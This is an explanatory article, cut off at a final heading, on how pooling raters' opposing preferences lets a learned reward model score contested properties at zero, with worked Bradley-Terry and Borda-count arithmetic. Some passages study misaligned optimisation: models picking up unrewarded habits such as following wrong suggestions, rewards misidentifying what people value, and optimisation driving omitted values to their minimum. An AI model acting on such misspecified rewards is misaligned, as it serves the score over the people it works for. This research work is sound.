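# Properties that rater disagreement makes invisible to a learned reward model

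## How a reward model learns from many raters

A reward model is a program that reads an AI system's answer to a question and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Developers build it from comparisons in which people called raters look at two answers to the same question and choose one. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score well.

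Suppose a company wants its chatbot to handle disputed questions well, such as whether a country should abolish the death penalty. It shows raters pairs of answers that are equally good except that one takes a side and the other only lays out both positions. Half the raters want a straight opinion, and they choose the answer that takes a side 88 times in 100. The other half think a chatbot shouldn't give its opinion, and they choose the answer that takes a side 12 times in 100. The company pools all the choices, without the raters' names, and trains a reward model on them. Overall, answers that take a side won exactly half their comparisons, so the trained model scores both kinds the same.

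Every rater in this case had a strong view, but their views cancelled out and left no trace in the score. A developer who inspects only the reward model will see the same result as if the raters had not cared at all.

### From paired answers to a trained policy

The standard procedure has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for statisticians. First, developers take a language model already trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good example answers so that it follows instructions. Next, they collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

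Raters compare answers rather than write example answers by hand, partly because comparisons cost less. Politeness, tone and harmlessness also have no single correct answer to copy, and most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write the ideal one.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the longer reply. The label records only that choice. The rater may have preferred the reply for its correct name, its caution or its fuller sentence, and only many more comparisons could separate these reasons.

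During the last stage, developers also subtract a penalty when the policy's answers differ too much from those of the reference model, usually the model produced by the first stage. The scores only estimate what people want, so without the penalty the policy could drift towards odd answers that score well by mistake.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that DPO still has an implicit score for each answer, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. DPO puts this score into the same formula for raters' choices that a reward model uses, so opposite choices still cancel.

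### The Bradley-Terry formula

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the chance that a rater chooses one answer over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2 and the chance that A wins is about 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 0.88, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5.

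Training finds the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If answers with a stand win 88 per cent of the time, the best-fitting difference in score is 2, and if they win 12 per cent of the time it is −2. These differences are log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A reward model trained only on the first half of the company's raters would score the stand at +2, and one trained only on the second half would score it at −2. The pooled reward model, trained on everyone's choices, would score it at zero, because the overall win rate is 50 per cent and the logarithm of 50 over 50 is zero.

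The fitting has worked correctly here, but the formula assumes that a single scoring function produced all the choices. Raheja and Pochhi list differences in raters' preferences as one of the ways real data violate that assumption.

### Features and weights

Writing a reward model's score as a weighted sum of features helps show what the model has learned about one property of answers. Each feature measures how much more of a property answer A has than answer B. The log-odds that A wins are the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Suppose A contains one more correct fact than B (weight 0.7), is a hundred words longer (weight 0.2 per hundred words) and takes a stand where B does not (weight 0). The sum is 0.9, so A's chance of winning is about 0.71. If A did not take a stand, its chance would still be 0.71. Fitting such a model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences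 between the paired answers.

This is a simplification, because real reward models are neural networks. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a part that produces one number, and train the whole network on comparisons. The new part often computes a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA has 4,096 of these, and none of them has to represent a nameable property such as candour or length. "The weight on candour" is then shorthand for how much the score changes, on average, when an answer becomes more candid but otherwise stays the same. That average depends on the questions. A network could reward candour about medicine and penalise it about politics, giving an average near zero even if the raters never disagreed, so a weight means little unless the questions it covers are specified.

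Even so, developers can measure weights of this kind. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes successive models that mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company compared outputs containing those words with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited. People noticed this unintended effect because the words became more common, but a weight of zero produces no comparable symptom.

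### Hidden context

A reward model's input is the question and the answer, so it can learn that raters want an opinion about films and would rather not have one about elections. But if one rater wants opinions about elections and another does not, the model cannot learn this, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two raters.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not shown to the reward model. The main case is the rater's identity, but they also list others, such as the day of the week and the instructions the rater was given. In a public Anthropic dataset, for example, one part compares answers for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and merging the two removes the record of which instruction produced each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that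 training on such data still combines the hidden views by a definite rule, a kind of vote count. The exact conditions under which that rule yields zero need a separate derivation.

In the paper's leading example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most prefer other material to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to offer less of it, and the students who depended on that information lose it. The paper suggests 80 per cent as a possible share of high-income users. If users always chose the material their income group prefers, the Pell Grant would win 20 per cent of comparisons, and its weight would be about −1.4 rather than zero. This is majority override, in which the weight clearly reflects the majority's preference and hides a minority's opposite one. It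 may well do more harm than cancellation, but it is easier to find because anyone who inspects the weights can see the −1.4.

### Four reasons for a weight of zero

Cancellation is only one way a feature can end up with no weight. If a developer measures the weight on taking a stand and gets roughly zero, some raters may have strongly favored taking a stand while others strongly opposed it, as in the company's case.

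The raters may also not care whether an answer takes a stand. If each of them picks the answer that takes a stand half the time, as if by coin toss, the pooled data show the same 50 per cent. In this case, the zero accurately reflects their indifference.

The two answers in each pair may also never have differed in whether they took a stand. If the company drew every answer from a chatbot that always declines to give opinions, no rater could reward or punish taking a stand. Liu and colleagues note more generally that comparisons can identify only the parts of a score that differ between the two answers. In a simple model with a penalty on large scores, the weight on taking a stand would then stay at zero. A neural network is less predictable because it may carry over some leaning from its earlier training, but any weight it gives to taking a stand did not come from the raters.

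The last possibility is that raters cared about a property, agreed on it and had the chance to judge it, but the reward model could not detect it. A rater may look up a court case and find that it does not exist, while a small reward model can detect only that the citation looks plausible. Length can cause the same problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model from the company Reflection, reports that AI judges become less reliable as the material they must read gets longer. Where they could, the model's developers replaced the judge with answers that a database query could verify. A judge that loses track of a 200-page document will put little weight on faithfulness to it, however much raters value that.

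These situations call for different responses. More varied pairs would help if the answers never differed in the property, and a better model would help if the current one could not capture it. Neither helps when raters' preferences cancel out, and nothing needs fixing when raters are indifferent. A developer cannot tell these situations apart from the reward model's zero alone, and needs information about individual raters and the pairs they saw.

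### Where developers still pool human choices

Cancellation can occur only when a reward is learned from human choices, and by late 2026 these are one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning from human feedback with two newer kinds, which use checkable rewards and rubrics. Checkable rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare the result with a known solution. Rubrics split quality into written criteria, which an AI judge assesses one by one. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. For example, a program can't check whether a chatbot should have given its opinion on the death penalty.

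The clearest public record comes from NVIDIA, which publishes much of its training procedure. It trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on three sources: HelpSteer3, its own collection of human preference judgments; votes from a public site where visitors compare chatbots; and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same sources. Its reward model reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA released the reward model with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), so outsiders can test it. Some models are trained without a learned reward model. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Lightning, gets only fine-tuning on text and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

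The companies with the strongest models disclose less. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", and that post-training steers the models toward the values in a written constitution. The card does not explain how the two combine. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists conversations from its products, synthetic data and material made by vendors and professionals, but does not mention preference labels or reward models.

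Reflection gives the fullest account of a mixed system. For the part of Beam's training concerned with human values, it combined automatic checks, rubrics, and a reward model calibrated to human judgments. Every two weeks, raters compared new answers to 200–300 prompts and scored them on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. A single "quality" factor accounted for most of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.95 with raters' overall preferences. This is evidence that people mostly want the same things when it comes to everyday quality, and that cancellation may be rare there. But none of the nine attributes concerns political slant or whether to give opinions at all, so the factor analysis could not detect disagreement about either.

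Reflection also reduces disagreement in the labels before they are used to train the reward model. Five raters judge each pair, and the label is the mean of the three ratings that agree most. Suppose raters divide evenly over answers that take a stand, and everyone in a camp gives the same rating. The camp with at least three of the five raters then sets the label. Half the labels will favour the stand and half will oppose it, so the weight over the whole dataset is still zero, though each label now looks decisive. If raters instead divide 60–40, the larger camp would set about 68 per cent of the labels, and the weight would be nearly twice what the raters' own choices imply. Reflection reports neither effect; both follow from the arithmetic of the rule. Anyone searching for cancellation in such data would need all five original ratings, because the label uses only three.

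## When opposite preferences cancel and when they do not

In the company's death-penalty case, the raters' choices cancelled completely because the two camps were equally large and equally firm. Real camps will rarely match that well. The amount of a weight that remains when they don't match can be calculated, and some of the results are surprising because pooling counts choices, so a strong preference can add only a limited amount to the count.

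### Two camps and one feature

Suppose again that answer A takes a stand and answer B does not. Supporters of taking a stand, at a weight of +2, choose A 88.1 per cent of the time, and opponents, at −2, choose it 11.9 per cent of the time. If supporters make 60 per cent of the choices, A's win rate is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576

The pooled reward model learns the log-odds of that figure, ln(0.576 / 0.424), or about 0.31. The plain average of the raters' weights is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The two numbers differ because pooling first averages the raters' chances of choosing A and only then converts the result into a weight. The same calculation for other groups of raters gives:

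| Raters | A's win rate | Learned weight | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at +2, 50% at −2 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% at +2, 40% at −2 | 57.6% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 80% at +2, 20% at −2 | 72.8% | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| 40% at +4, 60% at −1.525 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.69 |

When two camps have weights of +2 and −2, the learned weight stays within 0.1 of zero only if the larger camp makes no more than about 53 per cent of the choices. This narrow range is a reason to expect near-perfect cancellation to be uncommon. But even a 60–40 split leaves the learned weight less than a sixth as strong as either camp's preference.

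These are shares of choices, not people. If each opponent labels twice as many pairs as each supporter, preferences cancel in a group with two supporters for every opponent. They can also cancel without two distinct camps. Any spread of weights symmetrical around zero gives a learned weight of zero, including a bell curve on which most raters care a little and a few care a great deal.

### Votes can cancel when benefits do not

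Opposite preferences can also cancel when the camps differ in size, if the smaller camp is more consistent. In the table's last row, supporters are 40 per cent of raters and choose A 98.2 per cent of the time, 48.2 points above 50 per cent. Opponents are the other 60 per cent and choose A 17.9 per cent of the time, 32.1 points below. Both 0.4 × 48.2 and 0.6 × 32.1 come to 19.3, so A wins half of all comparisons. In general, two opposing camps cancel when share multiplied by distance from 50 per cent is the same for both.

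The average weight in this case is about +0.69. If the weights measure how much raters benefit, then taking a stand does more good than harm on average, and the reward model still scores it at zero. But that assumption may be wrong, because a weight of 4 strictly measures how reliably a rater picks one kind of answer, and people can be very consistent about things that matter little to them.

A camp's choice rate can differ from 50 per cent by at most 50 percentage points, however strongly its members feel. In the 80–20 split, if the opponents reject every answer that takes a stand, the learned weight falls only from 0.99 to 0.87. The average weight, by contrast, reaches zero when the opponents' weight is −8 and turns negative beyond that. A small group therefore cannot cancel a firm majority by caring more, but it can cancel a majority with a weak preference. For example, 10 per cent of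 raters who always choose B balance 90 per cent who choose A 55.6 per cent of the time.

### The effect on features that nobody disputes

Disagreement about one feature also weakens the learned weight on others. Suppose every rater gives an extra correct fact a weight of +1. If both answers in a pair take a stand, or neither does, the answer with the extra fact wins 73.1 per cent of the time and the learned weight is 1, matching the raters' weight.

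Now suppose the answers also differ in whether they take a stand, which equal numbers of supporters and opponents value at +2 and −2. If A has both the extra fact and the stand, the log-odds of choosing A are 3 for supporters and −1 for opponents. They choose A 95.3 and 26.9 per cent of the time, so A wins 61.1 per cent overall, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.45. If the extra fact is in the answer without a stand, the log-odds for that answer are −1 for supporters and 3 for opponents, and it also wins 61.1 per cent of the time. A fact that everyone values at 1 therefore looks less than half as valuable in these pairs, because most choices depend on the stand and the fact changes few of them. If half the pairs are of this kind, a single weight for the fact fitted to all the pairs is about 0.71.

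Cancellation therefore has a slight effect on the data that indifference does not. If raters did not care about taking a stand, the weight on the extra fact would be 1 in both kinds of pairs. A drop to 0.45 is only a hint of cancellation, because the weight would also drop if raters found some pairs confusing and chose more randomly. More generally, Raheja and Pochhi report that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them, so developers need rankings of three or more answers.

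### Pooling as a Borda count

Real answers differ in far more than two ways, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result that needs no list of features. They show that a pooled reward model scores one answer above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. In elections, the Borda count gives a candidate points for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, taken over all raters and all other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly picked pairs, a model free to give any answer any score, and a penalty on large scores. The result covers every kind of hidden context, not only differences between raters.

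Training raises an answer's score when the answer wins more often than the current scores predict, and lowers it when the answer wins less often. Apart from the small effect of the penalty, training stops when each answer's predicted win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ordering the answers by score must give the same result as ordering them by real win rate.

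Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on simulated answers, numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an answer at its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss decides whether an answer is worth twice its number or nothing. The average value therefore keeps rising with the number, but the Borda count drops sharply at 0.8. Under its definition, an answer just below 0.8 wins about 90 per cent of its comparisons, and one just above wins about 45 per cent. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely, so answers that were excellent half the time and worthless otherwise ranked below answers that were reliably good.

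The paper also gives a formula that shows why the strength of a preference has so little effect. An answer's Borda count is the share of all answers that a rater values less than it, averaged over raters. A rater who values one answer ten times as much as any other therefore adds no more to its Borda count than a rater who only slightly prefers it to the rest.

Pooled scores rank answers by average value if each rater's departure from the average is a separate random draw for every answer, always from the same well-behaved distribution. Disagreement of this kind is therefore harmless. Disagreement about a property is different because it is systematic. For example, a rater who favors taking a stand places a higher value than the average rater on every answer that takes one.

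Borda counts also reward exaggeration, as voting theorists have long known. If supporters in the even split chose the answer that takes a stand every time, instead of their honest 88 per cent of the time, the learned weight would rise from 0 to 0.24. Some zero weights could therefore be unstable if raters work out how developers use their choices.

### Why comparisons cannot recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed procedure for turning anonymous comparisons into scores can rank answers by their average value for every population. This holds even with unlimited data.

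Their Pell Grant example shows why. Suppose 80 per cent of the admissions assistant's users are well off and lose 1 unit of usefulness when it mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent, who are low-income students, gain 3. The average effect is −0.2. If the low-income students gain 10 instead, the average is +1.2. When users choose the response that suits them, both cases produce identical comparisons, so no procedure that relies on those comparisons can correctly judge in both cases whether mentioning the grant helps on average.

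Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula reveal something about the strength of their preferences, because raters with stronger preferences choose more consistently. But a developer needs to know who made each choice to see that consistency. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that anonymous choices do not determine the average reward. In the table above, for example, a win rate of 50 per cent is compatible with an average weight of 0 or +0.69, and reversing the signs gives −0.69 with the same win rate.

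Shirali and colleagues argue that the average is the right target. They prove that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking for all rewards that fit the same choices, and they see no good reason to weight people unequally. Siththaranjan and colleagues think averaging would serve the low-income students better, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

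The Pell Grant example also shows how little separates majority override from cancellation. The grant's weight of −1.4 assumed that all users always choose what suits their group. But the paper describes the cost to well-off students as a small inconvenience, so perhaps they choose mildly. If they pick other material 62.5 per cent of the time and low-income students always pick the grant, the grant wins

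0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

of its comparisons, and its weight is zero. The groups, their sizes and the direction of their preferences are the same as before.

### When pooling favours the middle

When there are more than two options, a reward model trained on pooled preferences can favour one that few people want. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which two people taste pairs of coffees at random temperatures. One loves iced coffee and the other loves hot coffee, and nobody records who made which choice. The iced-coffee drinker made 40 per cent of the choices. For large ranges of temperatures, the pooled chance of choosing either cup was close to one half, although both drinkers had strong preferences. The trained model favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker liked, though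 each preferred it to the other's favourite.

Dumoulin and colleagues then repeated the test with a small language model and two artificial raters, one preferring short sentences and the other long ones. Given a short and a long sentence, the first rater picked the short one almost always and the second about 5 per cent of the time, so their pooled choices would favour the short one only about 53 per cent of the time. The model trained on the pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either rater's taste did. As a control, the researchers trained a model on the choices of one artificial rater who liked both short and long sentences but not medium ones, and it learned to write both. The model could therefore represent two favourites, and the trouble came from merging two raters' choices. The team had separated the two coffee drinkers without using their names,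 but the same method failed on the sentences.

Shirali and colleagues construct a similar case with summaries. A third of raters value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The rest value medium at 1 and the others at 0. On average, short and long are worth 1.33 each and medium is worth 1, yet medium has the highest Borda count, by a tiny margin. By the formula, medium beats short or long in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and short and long tie exactly. The pooled reward therefore hardly distinguishes the three, and this loss of information is a much larger effect than the slight preference for medium.

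When preferences come this close to cancelling, incidental features of the data can decide the ranking. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equal groups strongly disagree about two answers, and a third answer makes up 2 per cent of the sample. Raising its share to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. The researchers also used a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. The answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group, and a moderate change in how often each answer appeared as a rival changed the winner. They chose this question as an illustration and estimated the rewards with a model, so the result does not show how common such reversals are.

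They also prove that no single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the choices of a mixed population. In the 60–40 split, an answer with one unit more of the contested feature has log-odds of winning of 0.31. With two units more, a single weight would give 0.61, but the raters' choices give only 0.39. The log-odds never pass 0.41, however large the difference, because the supporters make only 60 per cent of the choices.

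### What keeps preferences from cancelling

When opposite preferences are not evenly split, they usually leave some visible weight in the reward model. If one group is larger, its preference overrides the minority's, and the minority loses more than its size alone would suggest. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model in which developers average the preferences of a majority and a minority. In that model, if everyone reports truthfully, a minority with 30 per cent of the population gets its way in fewer than 30 per cent of decisions.

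Raters may also agree on the direction of a preference and differ only in its strength. If half of them put +0.5 on a feature and half put +3.5, the learned weight is about 1.4, which is below the average of 2 but well above zero. Some raters also use a rating scale more generously or more harshly than others. *PEBS* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting reward models to individual raters, notes that pooling such raters fits an average rater who matches no actual person. Pooling them distorts how strong a preference looks, but it cannot cancel the preference if all the raters lean the same way.

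Raters may disagree on only one topic. Suppose all raters give taking a stand a weight of +1 in nine-tenths of the comparisons, but split evenly between +2 and −2 on politics, which makes up the rest. The reward model can learn a weight near 1 on most topics and zero on politics. The average weight across all comparisons is then about 0.9, and a developer who checks only that figure will conclude that the model rewards taking a stand and miss the cancellation on politics.

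Prompts can also indicate which side the rater is on. Someone who asks "how can the state justify killing people?" reveals more about their views than someone who asks for a summary of the law. *MiCRo* (2025) uses this information by modelling each choice as coming from a mixture of rater groups whose proportions depend on the prompt. An ordinary reward model, if it is flexible enough, can pick up part of the same information. Suppose the wording of half the prompts makes it 90 per cent likely that the rater is a supporter, and the wording of the other half makes it 90 per cent likely that the rater is an opponent. The reward model can then learn +1.42 for the first half and −1.42 for the second. If the wording gives only 60 per cent confidence, it learns +0.31 and −0.31. In both cases the average over all prompts is zero, but the reward still favours one side on each prompt.

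How much a model can recover this way depends on where the prompts come from. When people write their own prompts, the wording reveals something about their views. When a company hands out the same prompts to everyone at random, the wording carries no information about the rater, and even a very flexible model can't detect the split.

### The dispute over conjoint experiments

Political scientists have argued about the same problem for years. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two hypothetical candidates with randomly assigned attributes. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, which measures how much a candidate's expected share of the choices changes when one attribute changes, averaged over respondents and the other attributes. This is close to a pooled weight on one feature, expressed in percentage points.

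Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, prove that this average can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Imai's conference slides, *Discussion* (2020), reproduce one of their examples, which has five voters. Three prefer a man to a woman within either party but care more about electing a Republican. The other two prefer women and care more about gender than party. Although most of the voters prefer men, the average effect of being male is −1/15. It is negative because the three voters choose mostly by party, so their preference for men decides few of their choices, while the other two choose mostly by gender.

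Strength of preference helped the minority here but did not help enough in the Pell Grant example, partly because the pairs were different. If two candidates differ in several ways, a weak preference often gives way to a stronger one, so strength affects how many choices an attribute decides. Strength has no such effect if the options differ in only one way and people always choose what they prefer, because a weak preference then decides as many choices as a strong one.

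Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) defend the average. They show that it follows a generalised Borda rule and argue that election researchers need a measure that combines the direction and strength of preferences, because it gives the effect on expected vote shares. In their example, most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but this would hardly ever change a vote, so an average effect near zero is correct. Imai concluded that the two sides agree on what the average measures and disagree only on whether it answers the question at hand. The average is not enough to identify cancelled properties, because trivial preferences and strong opposite ones can both average to zero.

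Later work tries to distinguish these cases using real data. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 1,191 people each judged three pairs of candidates. A neural network was trained to estimate the weight each person gave to candidates' attributes from 15 of the person's own characteristics, such as party, age and education. The average weight on a candidate being described as empathetic was −0.02, with 49 per cent of respondents in favour and 51 per cent against. The share in favour was 56 per cent among Democrats and 38 per cent among Republicans. The paper describes this as opposing preferences cancelling out.

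The same experiment shows that a small average can also hide near-agreement. Being male had an average weight of −0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but an estimated 83 per cent of respondents preferred women. Gender accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how respondents valued candidates, so most of them leaned the same way without caring much. In another experiment that Acharya and colleagues reanalysed, 1,605 Americans judged candidates who had, for example, supported prosecuting journalists. Fewer than 5 per cent of respondents favoured any of the seven undemocratic acts, and all seven had clearly negative weights. Disagreement was almost entirely about how much the acts mattered compared with party and policy.

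The empathy result is the closest of these to cancellation, but it is weaker than the company's invented case. The paper gives more than one set of party averages, and even the larger figures, +0.42 for Democrats and −0.28 for Republicans, are mild preferences. They correspond to choosing the empathetic candidate about 60 and 43 per cent of the time when nothing else differs. Three choices per person are also very little data for estimating individual preferences. *Estimands*, a chapter of a software guide to this kind of analysis, warns that estimating these requires a stronger design than estimating averages. Bansak and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to estimate the share of people who favour an attribute from a conjoint experiment of ordinary size. A network whose estimates were scattered around a true weight of zero would also put about half the respondents on each side,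 so the gap between the parties is better evidence of real disagreement than the 49–51 split.

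## What happens to a property the reward ignores

When raters' preferences about a property cancel, the learned score neither rises nor falls with it, so training does not directly push the policy toward or away from it. Training can still change the property indirectly, because the policy learns to give whole answers, and each answer has many properties. If the answers that score well also happen to contain more of the property, the policy will show more of it.

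### What training does to tied answers

The penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model is a constant, written β, times the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Shirali and colleagues start from a well-known result about the policy with the highest average score after subtracting this penalty:

probability under the policy = probability under the reference model × e^(score / β) / Z

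Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to a question add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the formula. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so any gain in score must equal the extra penalty. This is true for every pair only if the logarithm of each answer's ratio equals its score divided by β, plus a constant shared by all answers. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the formula.

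The formula multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same score by the same factor, so their relative frequency stays as it was in the reference model. Suppose that, before this training, the company's chatbot takes a side on the death penalty in 20 per cent of its answers, that the answers are otherwise equally good, and that β is 1. Training on the supporters' reward of +2 would raise the figure to 65 per cent, and training on the opponents' reward of −2 would lower it to 3 per cent. Training on the pooled reward leaves it at 20 per cent, which no rater chose and which comes from the text and example answers that the developers used earlier.

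This result does not depend on the exact penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy for a penalty that averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's. The formula for how scores affect the policy is different, but strategies with equal scores still keep their relative shares.

A tied property keeps its old share only under ideal conditions. Without a penalty, every mixture of tied answers scores the same, so the training goal doesn't fix their shares, and a real training run could drift towards one answer by chance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the expected score itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

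### Caveats that come with long answers

Suppose raters agree that longer answers are better but split evenly over caveats, such as a warning that the advice may not suit everyone. The reward model learns +2 for a long answer and zero for a caveat. In the reference model, half the answers are long. Caveats appear in 50 per cent of long answers and 10 per cent of short ones, which makes 30 per cent overall. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e², or about 7.4:

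| Kind of answer | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with caveat | 25% | 44% |
| Long, no caveat | 25% | 44% |
| Short, with caveat | 5% | 1% |
| Short, no caveat | 45% | 11% |

Long answers now make up 88 per cent of the total, and caveats appear in about 45 per cent of all answers, up from 30. Caveats still appear in 50 per cent of long answers and 10 per cent of short ones. A developer who examined only the reward model would miss the rise, and would have to count caveats in the policy's own answers to find it. If caveats had instead appeared in 10 per cent of long answers and 50 per cent of short ones, the same training would have cut their overall share from 30 per cent to about 15.

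*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. The change in the share of answers with a property equals the covariance between having the property and the factor by which training multiplied an answer's probability. In the example, that factor is 1.76 for long answers and 0.24 for short ones, and the covariance is 0.15, which equals the rise in the share of answers with caveats. The equation accounts for a change between two stages of training, but it cannot be used to predict the rest of the run.

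Researchers tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The reward depended only on the correct answer, but each prompt also included another person's suggestion, which was sometimes wrong. With four options, a guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so following suggestions earns more reward than guessing only if they are right more often than that. When suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong ones had almost no effect on the trained models' answers. When they were right 50 per cent of the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion, as did two of three at both 75 and 90 per cent. Models that never saw suggestions in training learned to answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly, so they did not need suggestions to do the task.

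These rewards came from checking answers rather than from raters, but the policy responds to a score the same way whatever its source. The runs that did not pick up the habit show that a link with the reward makes drift possible but not certain. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 patterns of internal activity while a model trained on school mathematics. Patterns initially associated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Five that had no link with correctness stayed near their starting levels, apart from some temporary changes.

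Reflection used a similar idea to predict Beam's behaviour. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a behaviour grows in proportion to how common it already is and to the average advantage of the answers that show it. An answer's advantage is how much better it scores than other answers to the same prompt, so the average reflects everything in those answers, including their length and accuracy. Under this rule, a cancelled property is stable only if answers with it score the same, on average, as answers without it. Reflection found that how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning helped to predict how common it would be later, but that training could still change this dramatically.

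A correlation in the comparisons can also cause the reward model itself to give a property the wrong weight. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on rewards learned from comparisons. One robot had to feed a person with a spoon. Most of the examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. The learned reward ranked 97.6 per cent of unseen test pairs correctly, yet the robot succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 99 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. If long responses in the comparisons nearly always contain caveats, a reward model may likewise assign caveats part of the value of length, even though raters' views on caveats cancel out.

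### Properties that compete with rewarded ones

An answer has limited room, so a caveat may displace another correct fact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this kind of competition mathematically. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but a shared limit means that, past some point, more of one requires less of another. A machine's reward rises with some of these attributes and omits the rest. If the machine optimises without limit and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its reward by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

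Their example is a website whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100, and the designers reward a machine for only the first two. If no quantity can fall below zero, the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The machine ends with about 7.1 of each rewarded quantity and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

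Only part of this applies to a cancelled property. The first theorem requires the shared limit and unlimited optimisation, but holds whatever people think of the omitted attribute. The second also assumes that people want more of every attribute, which is false when half the raters want less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". For a contested property, the minimum is the best outcome for raters who want less of it and the worst for those who want more.

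A strong enough penalty also stops training well short of unlimited optimisation. Suppose a caveat displaces one correct fact worth 0.7 and the answers are otherwise alike. With β at 1, caveats fall from 30 per cent of answers to 18. With β at 0.1, they fall below 0.1 per cent. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm disappears if the machine must keep the omitted attributes unchanged, though they consider this difficult when there are many such attributes and nobody has a full list. The penalty is a similar but much looser constraint, because it discourages every departure from the reference model, including those that raters asked for.

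### Leanings inherited from the base model

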